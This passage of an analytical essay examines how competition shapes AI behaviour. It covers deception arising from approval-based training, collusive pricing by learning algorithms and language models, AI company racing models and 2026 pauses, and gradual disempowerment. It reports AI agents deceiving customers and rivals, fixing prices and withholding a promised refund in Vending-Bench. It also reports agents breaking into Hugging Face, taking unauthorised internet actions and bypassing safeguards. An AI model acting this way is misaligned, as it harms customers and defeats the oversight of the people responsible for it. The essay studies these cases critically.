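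El and Zou's abstract for the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning makes the connection between success and harm look tighter than it is. It pairs a 6.3% increase in sales with a 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing, but the two figures come from different training methods. The sales figure is for Llama after rejection fine-tuning, when it won 56.3% of contests against the untrained model. The deception figure is for Llama after text feedback. Rejection fine-tuning increased sales more than text feedback did, but raised misrepresentation by only 5.7%. The abstract's election figures combine results from two different models.

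El and Zou report a strong positive correlation between success and harm in eight of ten cases, but the two did not always rise together. After rejection fine-tuning, Qwen won only 50.1% of the sales contests, so it had hardly improved, but its misrepresentation had risen from 0.91% to 1.43%. Llama became more popular on social media while spreading less disinformation.

### Was competition the cause?

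In El and Zou's experiment, the same model wrote both messages in each training contest. No rival firm responded to its pitches or took its customers. A company with no competitors could train a model the same way, by having it write two advertisements for the company's only product and training it on the one that test customers preferred. The experiment is therefore about training on an audience's approval. Competition gives companies a reason to train models this way, but they might do it anyway.

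Three further versions of the training would help to separate the possible causes:

- Keep one of the two messages at random. If harmful content still rises, the training itself is responsible and not the audience's choices.
- Ask the audience to score each message alone, and train on messages that score above a fixed standard. If harmful content rises as much as before, comparing rival messages is not necessary.
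- Show the audience the product description or news story along with the messages. If harmful content stops rising, the trouble was that the audience could not check the claims.

The random version would serve the same purpose as the random removals in Pilgrim and colleagues' market. The last would test the effect of an institution, since laws on advertising and product labels exist partly to give buyers information they can trust. El and Zou acknowledge that real users might know enough to punish invented claims. Their simulated customers saw only the pitches, so a false claim about silicone could win a sale without being penalised.

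Even without these comparisons, the experiment counts against premise 1 as an account of harmful behaviour. Neither model needed to want customers, and the training did not reward them for deceiving anyone. Keeping the more popular messages was apparently enough to make misleading ones slightly more common. OpenAI does limit some training of this kind, and its system refused to train GPT-4o mini on El and Zou's election task because of the political content.

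### Running a simulated shop

Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents by giving them businesses to run, built a simulation called Vending-Bench in which a model manages a vending machine for a year, ordering stock, setting prices and answering customers' emails. In the Arena version, several models run machines at the same location and can email one another, so they can compete, trade or make agreements.

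In February 2026, Andon Labs reported that Claude Opus 4.6 had made more money than earlier models, partly by dishonest means. It had been told to do whatever it took to maximise its bank balance after a year. Opus 4.6 persuaded its competitors to fix prices. It sent them to expensive suppliers while keeping its own cheaper ones secret, and sold goods at a large mark-up to a competitor that ran short of stock. It also promised a customer a refund and then decided not to pay it.

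Those profits belonged to the imaginary business, so this was selfish behaviour on a principal's behalf. It came from the model with the highest cooperation rate in Affonso's games. The two results are consistent, because fixing prices is a form of cooperation. Competitors who agree to charge more solve their prisoner's dilemma at their customers' expense. A model that readily cooperates with the other players in a game may therefore be worse for customers when it runs a shop.

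A model could reasonably interpret an instruction to do whatever it takes as permission to cheat, particularly if it suspects it is in a simulation. But the instruction can't be the whole explanation, because Anthropic reported that Opus 4.6 was more willing than earlier models to deceive other participants when told to pursue a narrow goal single-mindedly in a test of this kind. Andon Labs could measure how much the wording matters by running the same contest with an instruction to make a profit honestly and within the law.

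In 2024, the economists Sara Fish, Yannai Gonczarowski and Ran Shorrer varied the wording of the instructions in a simpler simulated market. Two copies of GPT-4 set prices for competing firms over many rounds, with instructions to maximise long-run profit. They could not send each other messages, and nobody told them to collude, but they settled on prices above the competitive level. Prices were lower, though still above that level, when the instructions included one more sentence about how undercutting the competitor usually increases sales. The firms, the customers and the goal of making a profit were the same in both versions.

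## AI agents in real markets and the race between AI companies

In Andon Labs' simulated vending business, Claude Opus 4.6 fixed prices by emailing its competitors. Much simpler software can learn to keep prices high without sending any messages, and some petrol stations and airlines already use software to set prices. Such software has no desires, so its behaviour shows that a market can lead sellers to keep prices high even without selfish motives.

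### Programs that learn to keep prices high

In *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (2020), Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues let learning programs set prices for rival firms in a simulated market. The programs used Q-learning, a form of reinforcement learning in which a program estimates how much each action will eventually earn in each situation. It usually picks the action with the highest estimate, sometimes tries another at random, and updates its estimate based on the resulting profit. The programs could not communicate, but they consistently learned to charge more than the competitive price, at which no firm can gain by changing its price alone.

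The market's demand formula shows why this is difficult. Each unit costs a firm 1 to make, and profits depend on both prices:

| Firm A's price | Firm B's price | A's profit | B's profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.47 (competitive) | 1.47 | 22 | 22 |
| 1.92 (joint monopoly) | 1.92 | 34 | 34 |
| 1.66 | 1.92 | 41 | 20 |

If both firms charge 1.92, A gains 7 in one period by cutting its price to 1.66. But if B responds by returning to the competitive price and A has to follow, A then earns 22 a period instead of 34 and soon loses more than it gained. The programs learned a version of this response, although nobody had programmed them to punish price cuts. After a cut, they charged low prices for a while, then gradually went back to high ones. Calvano and colleagues found the same pattern when they gave the firms different costs and when they changed the number of firms.

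Economists doubted that this would happen outside a simulation. *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (2026) notes that Q-learning programs need long, expensive training and that a competitor can exploit them. Real markets also change while a program is still learning.

### German petrol stations

In *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, Assad, Clark and colleagues (2024) studied what happened to competition after pricing software became widely available to German petrol stations in 2017. They did not know which stations had bought the software, so they looked for sudden changes in how each station set its prices. Most of these changes occurred around the time the software came into wide use.

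A station might also adopt software because its local market is changing, in which case a later rise in its margin might have nothing to do with the software. To deal with this, the researchers used adoption by a brand's headquarters to predict adoption by its stations, since a head office is less likely to be reacting to conditions on one street. In a working-paper version of the study, Assad and her co-authors reported these changes in margins, the difference between what stations charge for fuel and what they pay for it:

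| Local market | Change in margin |
|---|---|
| One station, which adopts | No increase |
| More than one station | +9% |
| Two stations, one adopts | No change |
| Two stations, both adopt | +28% |

If the usual margin is 10 cents a litre, a 28% rise adds 1.40 euros to the price of a 50-litre tank.

Margins rose only at stations with competitors, and in two-station markets only when both stations adopted the software, so the software probably weakened competition between them. If it had merely forecast demand better, stations without competitors should have benefited too. Calvano's programs learned to weaken competition by trial and error, but the fuel software may not have. Clark and Ershov (2023), in a summary also called *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, discuss how rival firms collude through a shared software supplier. The researchers knew of no direct evidence that any fuel brand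 or software company had behaved anticompetitively.

### Language models and the fear of a price war

Language models are already trained, so a shop can put one in charge of its prices immediately. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (2024), Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer, whose two versions of the instructions to GPT-4 appeared in the last section, used much the same market as Calvano and colleagues. They also investigated why the agents kept prices high.

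Each agent wrote down plans for the next period. The researchers went back to an earlier point in a run, replaced one agent's plan with a sentence about avoiding a price war, and let the run continue. The agent then set substantially higher prices. This is good evidence that such plans affect prices. They can't be the whole explanation, though, because only 239 of the 88,419 sentences in the agents' plans mentioned a price war. Agents also responded to a competitor's price cut by lowering their own prices for several periods, much as the Q-learning programs did. The main results held for GPT-5.2, a far more capable model, and the researchers found similar behaviour in auctions.

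Fish and colleagues compare their agents with the human managers in another study. Managers with stronger cognitive skills preferred to keep prices high, while those with weaker skills preferred to undercut and overestimated how much they would gain from it. So a seller may compete fiercely because it has misjudged the market, and a seller that reasons better may compete less and charge its customers more.

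Whether capable rivals compete or collude depends heavily on the market. Two petrol stations on the same road see each other's prices every day, so each can punish the other's price cuts. The hospitals and states that bid for ventilators in 2020 were buying in a hurry, often from strangers, and could seldom see other bids. They competed too much, whereas the petrol stations compete too little, so a rule that suits one case would be harmful in the other. Letting hospitals coordinate their bids might save lives, but letting petrol stations coordinate their prices would make drivers pay more.

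### Agents that bargain for particular people

Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) describes a trial in which AI agents traded real goods on behalf of different people. None of the simulated worlds described earlier tested agents that worked for different principals. In December 2025, Claude interviewed 69 Anthropic employees about what they wanted to buy and sell, and the company gave each of them $100 to spend. For a week, Claude agents posted listings, haggled and closed deals on the company's messaging system without consulting the people they represented. They made 186 deals worth just over $4,000, and the employees then exchanged the goods, which included a snowboard and 19 ping-pong balls.

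Both sides probably gained from most of these deals. Participants rated them about 4 on a scale where 1 meant unfair to one side and 7 meant unfair to the other, and 46% said they would pay for such a service. But some agents got better terms than others. Anthropic ran three more versions of the market, in which nobody carried out the deals. In two of these, each person had an even chance of getting Claude Opus 4.5, then the company's most capable model, or the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5.

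For the same item, Opus got $2.68 more than Haiku as a seller and paid $2.45 less as a buyer. The median price was $12. In one case, Haiku sold a broken folding bike for $38, and Opus sold the same bike to the same buyer for $65. People whose agent was Opus also completed about two more deals each.

These price advantages come at the other person's expense. If both sides switch from Haiku to Opus, the estimates imply that the price changes by only 23 cents ($2.68 − $2.45). Each person therefore has a reason to pay for a stronger agent, but the advantages nearly cancel when everyone does. Opus's additional deals may not be a net gain either, because some of them might otherwise have gone to people represented by Haiku.

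People with the weaker agent didn't seem to notice, and rated their deals as fair as everyone else did. Of the 28 people who had Haiku in one mixed market and Opus in the other, 17 preferred Opus's results and 11 preferred Haiku's, a split that could easily be chance. An agent's ability mattered more in this market than instructions to bargain aggressively, which had no detectable effect once Anthropic allowed for the higher asking prices that aggressive sellers had set.

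Anthropic was studying its own products, the participants were employees who had volunteered, and the evidence for differences between models comes mostly from deals that nobody carried out. The agents could haggle but had little opportunity to harm anyone. Agents with more access can do more damage. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a test. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, concluded in an August report that the agents were mainly trying to understand how the test scored them.

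### A race in which nobody has to be greedy

The companies that build these agents also compete with each other. Their managers have ordinary human motives, so observing them can't show whether AI developers would race without greed or vanity, though a theoretical model can show whether such a race is possible.

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams competing to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability drawn at random between 0 and *µ*, and chooses a level of safety between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Its score is its capability minus its safety, and the highest score wins. The winner's safety level is the probability that its AI works, and if it doesn't, there is a disaster, which is worth 0 to everyone.

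A team values its own success at 1 and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is what the paper calls enmity. If *e* is 0, the team doesn't mind who succeeds. If *e* is 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose there are two teams, *µ* and *e* are both 1, and neither team knows how capable anyone is. If both choose complete safety, each wins half the time, so the race is worth 0.5 to each. If one team cuts its safety to 0.9, it wins about 59.5% of the time, and the race is worth 0.595 × 0.9 = 0.54 to it. Both teams therefore cut their safety, and they keep cutting until they reach 0.5. Each then still wins half the time, but the winner causes a disaster half the time, so the race is worth only 0.25 to each. Neither team goes lower, because cutting to 0.4 alone would reduce that to 0.24.

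For any number of teams *n*, a small cut in safety of size *x* raises a team's chance of winning by *x*/*µ*. Winning instead of a rival is worth the safety level *s* times *e*. But the team would have won 1/*n* of the time anyway, and in those cases the cut adds *x* to the risk of disaster. The gain and loss balance when *s* = *µ*/(*en*), or at complete safety if this is above 1. With *µ* = 1, Armstrong and colleagues' formulas give these risks of disaster:

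| Teams and what they know | Enmity 1 | Enmity 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Two teams, no knowledge of capabilities | 50% | 0% |
| Two teams, each knows only its own capability | 67% | 56% |
| Two teams, each knows both capabilities | 67% | 42% |
| Five teams, no knowledge of capabilities | 80% | 60% |

Adding teams makes the race more dangerous when no team knows its own or its rivals' capabilities. A higher *µ* makes the race safer, because a team then gains less by skimping on precautions. The race is more dangerous when each team knows its own capability, because a weak team then knows it can win only by taking risks.

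A team can have high enmity for unselfish reasons. A company that wants a monopoly and one that sincerely believes its rivals would build something terrible could both have an enmity *e* of 1, and the model would predict the same behaviour from both. According to Semafor's summary of a January essay by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, he argued that democracies must develop AI fast enough to outpace autocracies, while being careful to avoid catastrophe. Someone who holds this view out of concern for other people still has a reason to race.

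The model assumes a single winner, although in reality several AI companies sell rival products. It also leaves out customers who could reject an unsafe product and governments that could impose a minimum level of safety. Its teams choose their level of safety once, rather than adjusting it from month to month as they watch one another. The model shows that a dangerous race can arise without greed, but its percentages are not forecasts.

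### What the companies did in 2026

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy sets out the precautions the company will take as its models become more capable. In February 2026, Anthropic dropped a pledge to pause development whenever its safeguards were inadequate. According to the Semafor report *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, it would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. In June, the company wrote that the world would benefit from being able to slow work on the most advanced AI, or halt it for a while, according to the blog post *Anthropic self-improvement, pause* (2026).

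In July, employees of AI companies published an open letter calling for slower development. Zvi Mowshowitz's *The Pacing of the Frontier* includes a comment that the letter was "a little vague" about its aims for the extra time. The commenter wanted to use that time for specific things, such as independent auditing and research into how models work.

On 11 September, Slashdot's *Altman Considers Slowing Down AI Development* (2026) relayed a report that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had told employees the company was open to slowing down alongside other leading developers. The next day Amodei published an essay, "We Must Pace the Frontier", which proposed placing independent evaluators inside AI companies. Anthropic adopted this proposal without waiting for its rivals, according to Mills's *Slowing AI Development Backed by OpenAI After 2026 Breach* (2026). Altman agreed that the pace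 should slow and said the shift towards safety would have drawbacks but be worth it, according to Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman Voices Support for ‘Pacing’ AI Development* (2026).

Elon Musk, who owns another AI developer, also supported Amodei. Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chip maker Nvidia, disagreed, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026). Nvidia sells the hardware on which developers train new models, so it would lose orders if they trained fewer.

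Both companies also stopped some of their own work:

| When | Company | What it stopped | What prompted it |
|---|---|---|---|
| By early September | OpenAI, then Anthropic | Some reinforcement learning | Agents in tests had taken unauthorised actions on the internet |
| September | OpenAI | Training and evaluation of its most capable models | An internal model had bypassed safeguards to reach the internet |
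| November | Anthropic | Pre-training of its next model, until at least January | No incident, according to Amodei |

*Anthropic follows OpenAI in pausing some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026) reported the earliest of these training pauses. *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026) covered the latest, which Amodei announced on 30 November. Anthropic also adopted an experimental 14-day wait before using any model that advances the frontier to help improve later models.

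Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, published their own proposals on the same day in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. They called for limits on how far AI may surpass human intelligence, and for shared safety standards so that more cautious developers would not fall behind. They wrote that the September pause had come at "a real competitive cost", and that OpenAI was making safety decisions without knowing whether other companies had comparable standards.

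### Trapped by rivals or drawn by profit?

One reading of this record is that the companies would like to slow down but cannot, because their rivals would overtake them. This would explain why Anthropic made pausing depend on having a lead, and why both companies want rules that apply to everyone. Amodei wrote in November that only a law could ensure every company complied.

The unilateral pauses count against a strict version of this reading. In a simple prisoner's dilemma, a company should never pause alone. Yet Anthropic postponed its next model when no incident had forced it to and no one else had promised to do the same.

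A pause by the leader is consistent with the race model. When both teams know how far apart they are, the leading team's safety level equals its lead divided by enmity. With a lead of 0.3 and enmity of 1, it can maintain a safety level of 0.3, because its rival could catch up only by abandoning safety altogether. Lotz describes Anthropic as at the forefront of development, and a company three months ahead can stop for six weeks and still be ahead. The pause was also partial. According to UA.News, smaller-scale research continued and was expected to make up some of the lost time. A year-long pause by a company that had fallen behind would be much harder to reconcile with the idea that companies are trapped in the race.

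On the other reading, the companies are racing because their leaders want money and status, and talk about rivals is an excuse. Money is certainly at stake. Anthropic raised $81.3 billion when it listed its shares on 19 November, eleven days before Amodei's announcement. *Anthropic self-improvement, pause* points out that it would be convenient for the company if its competitors paused while billions in revenue kept coming in. According to UA.News, Semafor editor Reed Albergotti argued that slowing down suits the developers because each new model costs more than the last.

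Anthropic's shares rose 16% on the day the delay was announced, but the company also joined a major share index that day and a broker began recommending it, so the rise can't be attributed to the delay.

The profit reading does not easily explain the employees' letter, since people who work for an AI company, and often own part of it, usually gain when it grows faster. The pauses are also hard to explain this way. Hornstein reported in *Anthropic, OpenAI ‘Pacing’ Spooks Some Startup Customers* that the companies' promises to slow down had worried some of their business customers. But the evidence that the September pause was expensive comes from OpenAI, which would like people to think it had made a sacrifice. A pause may also pay for itself if it prevents an accident that would drive customers away. Yet if all such benefits count as profit, it is hard to name a pause that could be evidence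 against the profit reading.

Status is even harder to test as a motive. In a post quoted by NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026), Altman wrote that supporting limits was not a natural position for him, and added, "I love technological acceleration, but I love people more". He may well mean it, but someone who wanted to be admired would write the same thing.

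The companies' support for legislation is similarly ambiguous. A company trapped by its rivals should welcome a law that slows everyone down, but so should a market leader that wants to keep newcomers out. David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, accused Anthropic in 2025 of using fear to get rules that would protect it from competition. The economist Alex Tabarrok responded to this kind of criticism by arguing that companies usually capture regulators slowly and in private, whereas people are arguing about AI in public and are wary of the industry.

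The details of a law would be better evidence of the companies' motives than their support for one. Amodei says new rules should apply only to developers at or near the frontier, but he hasn't said where the threshold should be. If Anthropic lobbied for a threshold that covered small competitors and did little to slow its own work, that would suggest it was racing for profit. Evidence that rivals had forced it to race would be stronger if it accepted strict limits on its own training and lighter ones on companies far behind.

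Some of the pressure to race comes from the rules. Competitors that agree to slow down may be breaking the laws against cartels, and UA.News reports that OpenAI asked members of Congress whether a coordinated slowdown would be legal. These laws exist to stop companies from restricting output and raising prices, as the petrol stations may have done. A joint pause also restricts output, even if its purpose is safety, so laws that protect customers by preserving competition may make it harder for AI companies to slow down when competition is excessive.

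OpenAI has also begun publishing its progress on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, hoping this will help set shared standards. In the race model, this resembles a change from teams knowing only their own capability to knowing each other's too. That change lowers the risk from 56% to 42% when enmity is 0.5, but the risk stays at 67% when enmity is 1. Openness about capability therefore helps rivals who could tolerate each other's success, but other rivals would also need an enforceable limit.

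### Can people lose control while every AI obeys?

A race between companies could lead one of them to build an unsafe system. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that competition could harm people even if every system did what its principal asked. According to the paper, companies, governments and cultural institutions serve people fairly well at present, partly because people vote and choose what to buy, and partly because these institutions need human workers, taxpayers and audiences. If AI replaces people in these roles, institutions will have less reason to keep people healthy, educated or content.

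Suppose an insurance company has a person review every decision its AI makes. A competitor drops the reviews, settles claims in seconds and charges less. Customers switch to the competitor, and the first company either drops its reviews too or goes out of business. Hendrycks predicted the same pressure to hand over decisions, but he expected the systems that spread to be selfish. Kulveit and colleagues argue that harm can occur even if the systems are perfectly obedient, because it comes from companies' incentive to use them.

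The same thing could then happen to governments. A state that depends on taxing its citizens' wages has reason to keep them working and to listen to their complaints. If most of its revenue came from taxing AI companies' profits, it would have less reason to listen. Those companies could also use their wealth to influence laws and public opinion, making it harder for voters to reverse the change.

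People might still become richer for a while. Kulveit and colleagues note that for over a century, about 60% of US output has gone to paying for labour. Suppose an economy produces 100 units and workers receive 60. If AI then raises output to 1,000 units but labour's share falls to 10%, workers receive 100.

| | Output | Paid to workers | Labour's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 100 | 60 | 60% |
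| After | 1,000 | 100 | 10% |

Workers can buy more than before, but they have far less influence over what the economy produces. Kulveit and colleagues call this relative disempowerment. It becomes absolute if people can no longer meet their basic needs, for example because AI-run businesses outbid them for land and energy. If the prices of what they buy doubled, the workers in the table would be worse off despite their higher pay.

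The argument combines a social dilemma among managers with selection, since managers who refuse to delegate "will eventually be displaced by those who do not". But as Alchian pointed out, selection removes firms only when losses force them to close. A law requiring every insurer to use human review would remove the advantage of dropping it, unless foreign insurers could undercut them.

*Why do we need social singularity* (2026), a critique of this and a similar scenario, argues that such accounts assume technology will progress without interruption while people gradually lose their power. That may not happen, because AI companies need paying customers, reliable electricity and governments that protect their property. Mass unemployment could threaten all of these long before people lost the power to object. Kulveit and colleagues would probably reply that AI may also give governments more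 influence over what citizens believe, making it harder for citizens to organise.

If every AI obeys its owner, a few owners may end up with power over everyone else. That would be bad for most people, but it is an old political problem, and humanity as a whole would not have lost control. Kulveit and colleagues doubt that the owners would be in control, because AI systems would make too many decisions too quickly for anyone to supervise. Owners who insisted on understanding each decision would lose to those who didn't. This argument assumes that the owners compete. A monopolist, which few people would want to live under, could supervise its systems closely.

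An obedient AI could also warn its principal that delegation is slowly weakening everyone's influence. But a manager who hears this still loses customers if he alone stops delegating. The warning would be more useful to a legislature, which can change the rules for every company.

The argument for gradual disempowerment is based on reasoning about incentives, and its main prediction is about an economy that does not exist yet. A large and lasting fall in labour's share of income would be early evidence for it, but would not be enough to show that people had lost influence. They might own shares in the AI companies, or vote to tax the profits and divide them among themselves.
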